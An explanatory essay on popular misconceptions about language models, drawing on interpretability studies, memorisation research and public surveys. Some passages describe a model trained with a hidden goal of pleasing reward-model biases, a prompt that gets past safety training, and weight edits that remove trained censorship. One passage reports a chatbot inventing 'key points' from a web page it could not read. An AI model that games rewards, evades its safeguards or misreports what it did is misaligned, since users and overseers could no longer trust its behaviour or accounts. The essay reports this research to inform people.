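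To add 36 and 59, the model used a less familiar kind of computation, with two paths in parallel. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the team asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

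The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which a period began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry was likely to be 45. Another cited volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, which puts volume 36 in 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model was calculating the year, even though the reference could have appeared in its training data.

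These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their best graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhymes, or the imitation may have lacked the right features.

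The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. It is related to sparse autoencoders, which can score well without finding a model's true parts, so its labels call for similar caution. The changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence than the graphs. They show that training on next-token prediction can produce planning and multi-step computation, but they don't show how often a model relies on either.

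### A proof with no original to copy

Calling a model "autocomplete" can also mean that it only rearranges what people have already written. A mathematical result from December 2026 is hard to explain as rearrangement. The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which map each vector in a space to another vector while preserving sums and multiples. A subspace is invariant if the operator maps every vector in it back into the subspace. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has at least one invariant line, which lets mathematicians break complicated operators into simpler pieces.

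The open question was whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space must have a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles, and a bounded operator stretches vectors by no more than a fixed factor. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators without such a subspace in the 1980s, but only on Banach spaces, a more general class.

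An internal Claude model proved on November 14, 2026 that the answer for Hilbert spaces is also no, and Anthropic published the five-page proof on December 2. The proof constructs an operator as the limit of operators built from ever larger finite-dimensional blocks. It then assumes this operator has an invariant subspace of the required kind and derives a contradiction.

The proof drew on a construction that Claude had read on November 5, from an October result by OpenAI on a related and more modest problem. OpenAI's construction keeps the blocks separate, whereas Claude's connects copies of the same block through small perturbations, a step that the existing proof did not supply. A paper Enflo posted in 2023 had even argued the opposite, that every such operator does have an invariant subspace.

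In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked version of the proof and ran it through three independent proof checkers, which all accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not just the Banach spaces for which Enflo and Read had already settled the problem.

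The result rules out copying a finished proof, but it doesn't show how the model found the argument. Later training and the software around the model may also have contributed much of the ability, so the result doesn't show what next-token pretraining can do alone.

### What "stochastic parrots" meant

People often use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to mean that a model can't produce anything new. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who introduced the phrase in 2021, argued that models stitch together linguistic forms without reference to meaning. According to Lin's summary, they also criticised the growing scale of language models, the origins of the training data and the harms of synthetic text that seems human.

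That claim is about what a model's words refer to, not which tasks it can perform. Finding a "Texas" feature doesn't refute it, because the feature connects words about Texas with other words, and people can still disagree about whether this amounts to understanding what Texas is. The concerns about data and harm don't depend on the answer. If fluent text misleads people, a more capable model could make the problem worse.

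The autocomplete story therefore doesn't establish what a model can or can't do. For example, a software company can't infer from a model's training to predict text that it will only repeat known security flaws and miss unknown ones in the company's code. The company would need to test the model on that code, with the tools and settings that an attacker or an employee would use.

### How researchers measure copying

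The lookup story, which pollsters have also asked the public about, has become part of copyright disputes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) write in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that plaintiffs present models as giant copy machines, while defendants reply that the weights contain only "statistical correlations".

To test whether a model has memorised a passage, researchers take 100 tokens of text and give the model the first 50. They then calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

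p = p(token 51) × p(token 52) × … × p(token 100)

This product shrinks quickly. If every token had a 90% probability, the model would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They applied the test to 200 books and 14 open models, moving through each book ten characters at a time. For each book, they reported the share of the text in at least one extracted passage.

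To check whether models could reach the threshold of one in a thousand by chance, the team tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one of these books, a novel, only the copyright notice and popular quotations exceeded the threshold. No other passage reached even one in a quadrillion. A probability of one in a thousand is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

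The results varied widely between books and models. The table shows how much of two books the team could extract with a probability of at least 1%. All three models were trained on a collection that contained both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

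Most of the 200 books were like *Sandman Slim*, with little or no text that could be extracted from most models. Averages can therefore be misleading. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but effectively all of *1984* and the Harry Potter book. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the team got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the Harry Potter book's 304 pages, though they had to supply chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped.

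The standard test also misses some memorised text. The team could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Requiring an exact match excludes more memorised text. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that differed slightly from the original, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, rose from 1.42% to 2.57% (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*).

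The book study covers models from 2024 or earlier, and half of its books were chosen deliberately, many for their popularity. The models it tested only continue a text and lack the chat training and output filters of a commercial product, so its rates don't show how often a current chatbot would reproduce a book for an ordinary customer.

### Between storing copies and storing nothing

The extraction results refute the claim that models store nothing. A short prompt doesn't contain the rest of *Harry Potter*, so the information must come from the weights. It is still accurate to say the weights hold "statistical correlations", but correlations strong enough to reproduce a chapter word for word also encode a copy of it. Whether that makes the model itself a copy under the law is a separate question for the courts.

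A language model doesn't have enough room to store copies of everything it was trained on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) distinguish information about particular training texts from general knowledge of the process that produced them. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and estimated that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter.

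If the same figure held for a model with 70 billion parameters, its capacity would be 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. If that model were trained on three trillion tokens, the size of the Dolma collection, it would have about 0.08 bits per token, which is far too little to store ordinary prose exactly.

The estimate depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for very small transformers that had to memorise random labels. Neither figure necessarily applies to large models, but the lower one would leave even less room for copies.

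Morris and colleagues also found that their models memorised training texts until they reached capacity. With more data, the models began to generalise and memorised less about individual texts. A model is therefore most like a lookup table when it has little training data for its size.

The addition example shows why general rules save space. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries, while a table of final digits needs only 100 if the other digits come from an estimate of the sum's size. Haiku 3.5 uses something like a lookup table here, but it looks up an intermediate result rather than the final answer.

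People are most likely to go wrong when they apply a general rate to a particular work. An author or developer who wants to know whether a model has memorised a book would need to test that book on that model. Training on the book doesn't prove that the model memorised it, and an average extraction rate below 1% doesn't prove that the book is absent from the weights.

### Where safety behaviour comes from

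The idea of a removable safety filter accurately describes the input and output filters in many products, which a company can change or remove without altering the model's weights. Lin objects to describing safety training this way, because that training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The model isn't neutral before safety training either, because its pretraining data already contains biases, omissions and social norms.

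The open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has both kinds of restriction. In its official app, filters on the company's servers can interrupt or replace answers about politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Part of the censorship is also trained into the model's weights. According to Lin, outside groups modified the weights so that the model would answer such questions, and these groups reported that it largely kept its benchmark performance. This is evidence that a trained restriction can be partly separable from a model's other abilities, but safety behaviour other than political censorship may be harder or easier to separate.

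A common form of reinforcement learning helps explain why fine-tuning might make only a shallow change. Developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model's probabilities:

objective = average reward − β × average of log(p_new(x)/p_old(x))

Here x is a text written by the new model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, each text's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(R(x)/β), where R(x) is its reward.

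Suppose a model refuses a certain request half the time and otherwise complies. Refusing earns a reward of 1, complying earns 0, and β is 0.5. The ideal solution multiplies the weight of refusing by exp(2), or about 7.39, so the model now refuses 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or about 88%, of the time. It can still comply, and does so about 12% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, and it can change the model's internal computations in ways the formula doesn't describe.

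Studies of Haiku 3.5 have found examples of both older and newly formed parts. Lindsey and colleagues examined a prompt designed to get around its safety training and found some internal paths that pushed the model towards complying and others that pushed it towards refusing, which fits the idea that safety training leaves earlier abilities in place. They also found features for "harmful requests" in general, active mainly in conversations between a person and an assistant. These combined signals from more specific features, which were active mainly in the kind of text used for pretraining, so fine-tuning had apparently built a new concept out of older ones.

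The same team found that the model can decline to answer because a subject is unfamiliar. In conversations, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people or subjects suppress them. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model respond as if an unfamiliar subject were familiar. This kind of refusal depends on the model's own knowledge, so it is hard to describe as a separate filter.

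### Shallow changes with broad effects

Further evidence comes from a model whose trainers gave it a hidden goal of satisfying known biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for habits such as adding chocolate to recipes and encouraging people to vote when a conversation turned to politics. The model also learned to satisfy biases it had never been rewarded for.

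Lindsey and colleagues found that features for these biases were active in every conversation they examined between a person and the assistant, whatever the subject. After the model had listed some law schools, the team sampled 50 continuations. The model told the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes in 42% of them and encouraged the user to vote in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

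This change to the weights had a broad effect, reaching conversations unrelated to the rewarded examples. The effect was also shallow in one sense, because suppressing one group of features removed most of it. The habit of recommending chocolate was more deeply embedded. When the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, general cooking features had most of the influence and the bias features had less.

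This model's training was meant to instil a goal, so the effects of ordinary safety training may not spread as far beyond the behaviour it targets. The experiment still shows why a developer can't assume that fine-tuning changes only that behaviour. Lin recommends comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, with the same external filters, to see which behaviours and abilities have changed. Outsiders often can't make that comparison for a closed model, or tell whether a refusal comes from its weights or from an external filter.

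The filter story can also lead a buyer to trust safety training too much. Suppose an insurer licenses a safety-trained model and fine-tunes it on its own claims letters. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the safety behaviour, so the insurer needs to repeat the safety tests on the finished model. It may not do so if it thinks of the safety behaviour as a separate layer that fine-tuning can't affect.

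## Surveys and text studies: who believes these explanations

Pollsters have asked a large sample of the public about two of the six folk explanations, lookup and autocomplete. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults. They weighted the results to represent the country and gave a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They also released the data, which *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses. One question was about what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, and the answers divided as follows:

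- "looking up the exact answer in a database": 45%
- "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned": 28%
- following "a script of prewritten responses": 21%
- passing on answers that a human writes in the background: 6%

Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word prediction. If regular users are the roughly 30% of respondents who used chatbots at least sometimes, their margin of error is nearly six points, so the small differences from the full sample could be due to chance.

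Another question was about how AI systems learn to write. Here 39% chose the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users and college graduates chose the best answer more often. At least 11% of all respondents (39 minus 28) knew that the system had learned from text but did not choose word prediction. Some of them may think that it stored the text and now looks things up in it.

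### What the 45% measures

The database answer is wrong about the model but partly right about products that search the web, including search engines that put an AI summary above their results. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in the same month as the Searchlight poll, 65% said they at least sometimes saw these summaries. Use has probably grown since then. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots and 60% read AI Overviews, Google's version of the summaries.

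"The exact answer in a database" is a poor description even of these products, but none of the other three options mentions searching. Someone who knows that a chatbot searches the web and then writes a summary has to choose between an answer that covers the searching and one that covers the writing.

Some people describe both steps in their own words. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), eight of 18 participants (44%) thought of ChatGPT as a "super searcher", which runs a live search of the internet, or of a database drawn from it, and then combines what it finds. Six gave an account closer to word prediction, and four described something like magic. With so few participants, the true share who hold the "super searcher" view could easily be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds, even if the researchers had chosen them at random.

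The wording of the options also matters. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* used a similar question to check whether participants had followed its explanation of language models. The question was how LLMs generate text, and the wrong answers included "By using search engines" and "By copying text it has been exposed to". These options separate web search from memorised text, which the Searchlight option combines. Because the question was about the model, "By using search engines" is clearly wrong, but it would be partly right for a chatbot with a search tool.

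The poll's published answers add up to 100% without a "don't know" category, although 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot. Some of them must have guessed, but random guessing can't explain why the database came first, because people who picked evenly among the four options would have added the same number of points to each. Only 6% chose the human writer, so random guessing added at most six points to any option. Subtracting six points from each option would leave the database with 39 of the remaining 76 points, or 51%. It is harder to rule out that people guessed whichever option sounded most plausible, which could have favoured the database because it is a familiar idea.

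The 45% therefore combines people who think the model stores answers, people describing a product that searches, and people who had no view until they read the options. Nobody has measured how large each group is. If a third of the 45% had a searching product in mind, that would leave 30% for the lookup explanation of the model itself, about the same as for word prediction. The poll is good evidence that most Americans did not choose word prediction when offered it, but weaker evidence that nearly half believe a model looks up stored answers.

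People who chose word prediction don't necessarily understand how the models work either, since that option is the popular autocomplete explanation. Others may have rejected it because "guessing" sounds too careless for a system that often gives them correct answers.

*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who think AI looks up answers in a database will trust false answers too much. The poll's figures leave this uncertain. About 51% of respondents knew that AI systems can make things up, so at least 23% knew this without choosing word prediction. They may have chosen the database, the script or the human writer, but the published totals don't show which.

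A better question would ask people to predict whether a chatbot with its search tool switched off will give exactly the same answer when asked the same question twice. Someone who believes the answers are stored should say yes, while someone who knows that the program draws each word at random from a list of likely ones should expect the wording to vary.

### What people say without a list of options

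Many people's ideas about how language models work are too vague to match any option in a poll, and a poll that requires a choice can make those ideas look more definite than they are. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* draws on interviews in the United States and India about how people find and judge information. Many interviewees said that chatbots "know", "understand" or "think", which CNTI attributes to their lack of a clear vocabulary for what chatbots do. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), a study of 16 people, most participants' ideas about the system were too abstract to explain a single search.

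Open questions have the opposite weakness, because people mention only what comes to mind. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a study that asked students why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text, before and after they trained a small model of their own. Across 162 pairs of answers, misconceptions, such as the idea that the model "searches the web" or mistranslates from English to Finnish, fell from 37 mentions to 10.

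At most 23% of the students volunteered a misconception at the start, since some may have accounted for more than one of the 37 mentions. They didn't necessarily understand models better than the adults in the Searchlight poll, because a student can blame an error on poor training data and still believe that the model looks up its answers. The fall to 10 mentions is encouraging, but it may be partly due to students repeating terms they had just learned. The researchers say the exercise did not give students a complete or expert understanding.

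### People who use models at work

The evidence on practitioners is mostly about the lookup story and comes from small groups of people who write code or work for technology companies. None of the studies described here asked practitioners whether a router sends questions to specialists, whether attention heads have perspectives, whether reasoning is a search, or whether safety training is a removable filter. None focused on managers, clinicians, lawyers or officials.

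Brachman and colleagues interviewed 24 employees of a large international technology company for *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025). According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 of them talked about search when describing a chatbot they had just used, and nine mentioned concepts such as large language models. At least two must have mentioned both. Lin cites this study as evidence that users confuse generating text with searching.

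But the participants who mentioned search were right about an important part of the product, because they had used the chatbot to find information and it did consult sources. They were more clearly mistaken about how the chatbot decided what to do. According to a summary in O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, users commonly expected fixed rules, such as a decision tree, when a language model was choosing which tools to use. That mistake could matter at work, because fixed rules would handle identical requests the same way and a language model may not.

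Scientists who write code have similar ideas. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several participants described ChatGPT as a search engine, and some used it as a calculator or said it could calculate like one. The paper points out that someone who thinks ChatGPT consults a software library's documentation might reasonably stop reading the documentation, but it leaves this untested as a question for further research.

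O'Brien and colleagues looked for such beliefs in what people typed to chatbots. They started with 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, taken from a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The service could not access the web, run code or remember earlier conversations. Neither the model nor the product could look anything up, so the ambiguity in the Searchlight question does not arise here.

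Language models selected candidate conversations, and people checked each one. In 450 conversations, about 4% of the total, the user asked for something the service could not do. The user expected it to read a web page or another live source in 221 of these, treated it as a calculator in 85, and asked it to run code in 84.

The 4% can't be compared directly with the poll's 45%. A programmer may believe that every answer comes from a database, but this shows up in a conversation only if it affects a request, for example by leading the programmer to paste in a link. Some users may also have been testing what the service could do. The share also depends on the definitions. The team flagged 10% of an earlier random sample of 500 conversations using broader categories. They dropped some of those categories because coders couldn't agree, for instance, on whether asking if a program "works" implies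 that the chatbot can run it.

The logs suggest why experience might not correct the lookup story. Users at 144 internet addresses asked the chatbot to read a link. Users at 26 of those addresses (18%) did so in more than one conversation, and they accounted for nearly half of all conversations with such a request. Nobody asked for a picture or other non-text output in more than one conversation from the same address.

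Users may not notice when a chatbot fails to read a web page, whereas a missing picture is obvious. The chatbot gave an explicit correction in only about a quarter of the conversations about links. In one conversation, it listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. O'Brien and colleagues note another possible explanation, that people whose requests visibly failed stopped using the service. If unnoticed failures are the reason, they may also help explain why regular users in the Searchlight poll did no better than other people.

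These users were anonymous, so the study can't show how common the mistakes are among professional developers. What counts as a mistake also changes quickly as products change. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default, so the same request to run code could be a mistake in one version of a product and sensible in another.

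### What engineers make of reasoning traces

The evidence closest to the reasoning-as-search story comes from *Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 26 people at a large technology company and 10 software engineering students about the reasoning traces that coding agents display, then interviewed four of them. Each participant read a short explanation of traces and an example from Cline, an open-source coding agent.

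Some participants thought that switching on reasoning made the answer more accurate, but they ignored the reasoning trace and judged the answer for themselves. Others found the traces too long or too technical. One said the agent seemed to be "talking to itself", and another noticed that it "repeats itself but just rearranges the words".

When an answer was wrong, several engineers went back to the trace to find the cause. This makes sense only if the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, and the measurements of R1 and GPT-OSS suggest that this is a safer assumption for hard questions than for easy ones. Checking the trace doesn't show that the engineers believe the model searches, because they could look for a mistake in a single line of reasoning without expecting to find rejected branches.

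Catalan and colleagues asked about usefulness, not mechanism, and most of their participants worked for one company. Their results can help designers decide how to display a trace, but can't show what share of engineers hold any particular theory of reasoning.

Working in the industry may not be a good sign of knowledge about AI either. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, compared Americans' views on regulation with their scores on a knowledge test. Frequent users, self-described experts and people in the technology industry tended to have views similar to those of low scorers. Similar opinions don't show that these groups also scored badly, but they are a reason to test what practitioners know instead of relying on their job titles or self-ratings.

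### An even split among researchers in 2022

Specialists have also disagreed about how to describe language models. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that develops and studies language models. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so it does not show what researchers think now.

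The main results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". When the statement was about models that also learn from images or other kinds of data, 67% agreed.

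The statement was about what some model could do, so a researcher could agree with it and still think that every model of 2022 was a sophisticated autocomplete. That is more cautious than a common summary of the result, that researchers are evenly split on whether language models understand language. The paper's abstract uses similar words to that summary. Michael and colleagues also chose not to define "understand", and asked people to use the definition they thought the field should adopt. Two researchers with the same view of how a model works could therefore give opposite answers.

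The even split also depends on who replied. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, and 58% among men and 37% among women. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. For the total to be 51%, respondents outside the United States must have averaged about 37%. With Americans at 35% of the sample, overall agreement would be:

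0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37% ≈ 45%

The membership only roughly matches the researchers the survey was meant to represent, so 45% isn't a better estimate of what the field believed. But the figure shows that the narrow majority could have been a minority if the survey had had a different mix of countries.

Respondents also predicted how their colleagues would answer. Their average prediction for the question about understanding was 49%, which was close to the actual result. But they expected 47% to agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, and only 17% did. Since even specialists can misjudge their colleagues' beliefs this badly, a survey is much better evidence than impressions from conferences or social media for a claim that "most engineers think" a model works in a certain way.

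### Human-like language in papers and news

Text studies can cover far more people than interviews and follow changes over many years. Researchers measure how often papers or articles describe a system as if it were a person. Lin summarises several of these studies. In computer science papers, human-like descriptions of technology have become more common over time, and news coverage of the research amplifies them. After the release of ChatGPT, news stories focused more on danger and more often described AI in human terms. Another analysis found human-like metaphors in UNESCO's guidance on generative AI for education and research.

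These studies show which descriptions readers encounter, but it is harder to infer what the writers believe, because counting words doesn't distinguish between the reasons for using them. An engineer who can describe the arithmetic exactly may write "the model thinks" to save space, while CNTI's interviewees used the same word because they had no other.

Word counts can also rise when beliefs stay the same. Researchers now write more about systems that hold conversations, and they use words like "answer" and "refuse" more for such systems than for a spelling checker. Some technical terms are also metaphors. A paper about routing has to mention "experts", and one about transformers has to mention "attention", even if it is meant to show that the ordinary meanings of those words are misleading. To count folk explanations, researchers would need to look for whole claims, such as "the router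 sends medical questions to the medical expert", and check whether the writer was asserting or criticising them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. The more often people used ChatGPT, the more conscious experience they attributed to it. Using a chatbot may encourage this belief, or people who already see chatbots as human-like may use them more, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show which is true. A person can also hold this belief alongside several of the folk explanations, such as the idea that ChatGPT looks up its answers.

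## Experiments and expert surveys: do explanations change trust and judgments of risk?

Surveys can show what chatbot users believe, but not how those beliefs affect them. Experiments can test those effects by giving similar groups of people different explanations and comparing what they think and do afterwards. So far, researchers have mostly tested broad descriptions of language models, and lessons that combine how the models work with practical advice. None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of telling people that the experts in mixture-of-experts models are topic specialists, that attention heads are perspectives, or that reasoning is a search.

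### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* describes a November 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos or none. The participants had little knowledge of AI and no background in computing. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had a similar introduction, conclusion and passage on training data. In the machine video, a narrator explained next-word prediction, attention and the random choice among likely words. The tool video covered uses for language models and tips for writing requests. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

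Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Its ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but nearly identical for bodily ones. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the narrator had mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not measurably change these ratings.

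The companion group credited models with the most mental life but trusted their output the least, averaging 4.31 on another seven-point scale. The tool group trusted it the most, at 4.77, and the other two groups fell in between. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48), and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). These figures don't support the idea that telling people a model "only predicts the next word" dampens their enthusiasm.

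It is unclear how well participants understood the videos. Before starting, they had to pick the right description of their task from four options, but this only showed that they had read the instructions. After the video, they listed one or two things they had learned. The researchers excluded people for rushing or inattention, not for misunderstanding the explanation.

In August 2025, the team ran a second experiment with 604 people, and the companion video affected beliefs in much the same way. This time, participants also answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading responses from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of the responses were correct and, independently, half were self-contradictory.

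Participants chose Theta's answer about 75% of the time whichever video they had watched, with group averages between 74.4% and 76.6%. The one exception was that agreement fell more sharply in the machine group when responses were contradictory. It fell from 87% for consistent responses to 57% for contradictory ones, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all participants. The larger drop does not necessarily show better judgment, because half of the contradictory responses gave the correct answer, and rejecting more of them would not in itself make anyone more accurate.

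The videos differ in purpose more than in accuracy. The machine script includes a version of the perspectives story, in which the text undergoes "many attention operations, each focusing on a different clue". The study is good evidence that a short video can change what people think a model is, but it also suggests that this change may have little effect on whether they accept the model's answers.

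### Lessons about how models work

Health researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of explaining how a model works. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards describing risks, either in general or for health specifically. Two of these four first read cards explaining why the risks arise, for example that a model generates text by probability and that its sources are hard to trace.

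On a five-point scale, trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the risk cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Adding the mechanism cards had a smaller and less certain effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold in one test (p ≈ 0.07) and narrowly met it in another. People evidently responded more to descriptions of what goes wrong than to explanations of why.

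The cards did not help people feel more able to decide when to use AI. Confidence in that decision was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a short test of AI knowledge were more confident after reading the cards, but they ran 15 exploratory tests of this kind. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold about 54% of the time (1 − 0.95^15).

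Lower trust is useful only if people become more cautious where caution is warranted. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* randomly assigned 592 Australian adults without university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. Their average willingness to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, the kind that normally need a clinician's interpretation, was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 after neither. Their willingness to ask lower-risk questions did not change. The trial measured stated intentions and did not track what participants later asked.

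A small study of actual decisions had less encouraging results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight mathematics puzzles with answers suggested by ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. First, 19 students read a text explaining next-token prediction, the model's limits and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction.

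| | Longer text | Introduction only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a correct suggestion | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Average of the two errors | 42.8% | 37.5% |

Only the second row shows a statistically significant difference. The longer text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general, without clearly helping them recognise its mistakes. They also reported learning more about how ChatGPT works than the other group did. The study had too few students to rule out a useful reduction in accepted errors. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice from other AI systems.

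Practice may matter more than explanation. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how language models work and fail and practised judging prompts and answers. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems. They were given suggested prompts, some of which left out necessary information. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were about as willing as the others to accept good prompts, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything.

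The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. The design also can't show whether the pupils benefited from the explanation of language models or from the practice. A company planning staff training would need to know which, because a slide on next-token prediction is much cheaper than two hours of supervised exercises.

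### Human-like cues

A chatbot's manner can also give people an idea of what it is, without any explanation. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested how human-like a chatbot seemed by varying its design in a study of 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone, uneven response times and a warm manner. The least human-like version had a robot icon and kept to facts.

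Participants rated the human-like version of the chatbot 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and wrote more to it. But in a game with real stakes, they entrusted nearly the same number of points to each version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest this is because the human-like manner did not make the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent. Human-like design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while one version of it lowered trust in Japan. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, so the findings may not apply to medical or financial advice.

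Other studies link a human-like manner with trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people hold more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Both warmth and competence predicted trust. The studies may disagree partly because they measure trust in different ways, since people's ratings of a chatbot may not match how they use its advice.

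Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found a mismatch between stated trust and behavior among 410 Americans. The participants compared the populations of countries and could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Those who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25) but were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (−0.10). Those who rated its intelligence highly took the advice much more often. The researchers measured these beliefs but didn't change them, so the results can't show that believing a chatbot is intelligent makes people follow its advice.

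Describing a model in human terms can make people rely on it less. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant when told it might have values of its own. It also cites earlier research in which presenting an assistant as an expert or companion increased reliance. The effect seems to depend on which human quality the description suggests. Writers may welcome advice from a friend but want to check the work of an assistant with its own agenda.

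### The feeling of understanding

In the video experiment, people who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings of the models' mental capacities than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7), although the videos gave very different accounts. This resembles an older finding in psychology.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overrate how well they understand everyday mechanisms such as zippers and bicycles. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the usual test. Participants rate their understanding of several devices, write a step-by-step explanation of how one of them works, and rate their understanding again. If the second rating is lower, writing the explanation has shown participants that they understood less than they thought.

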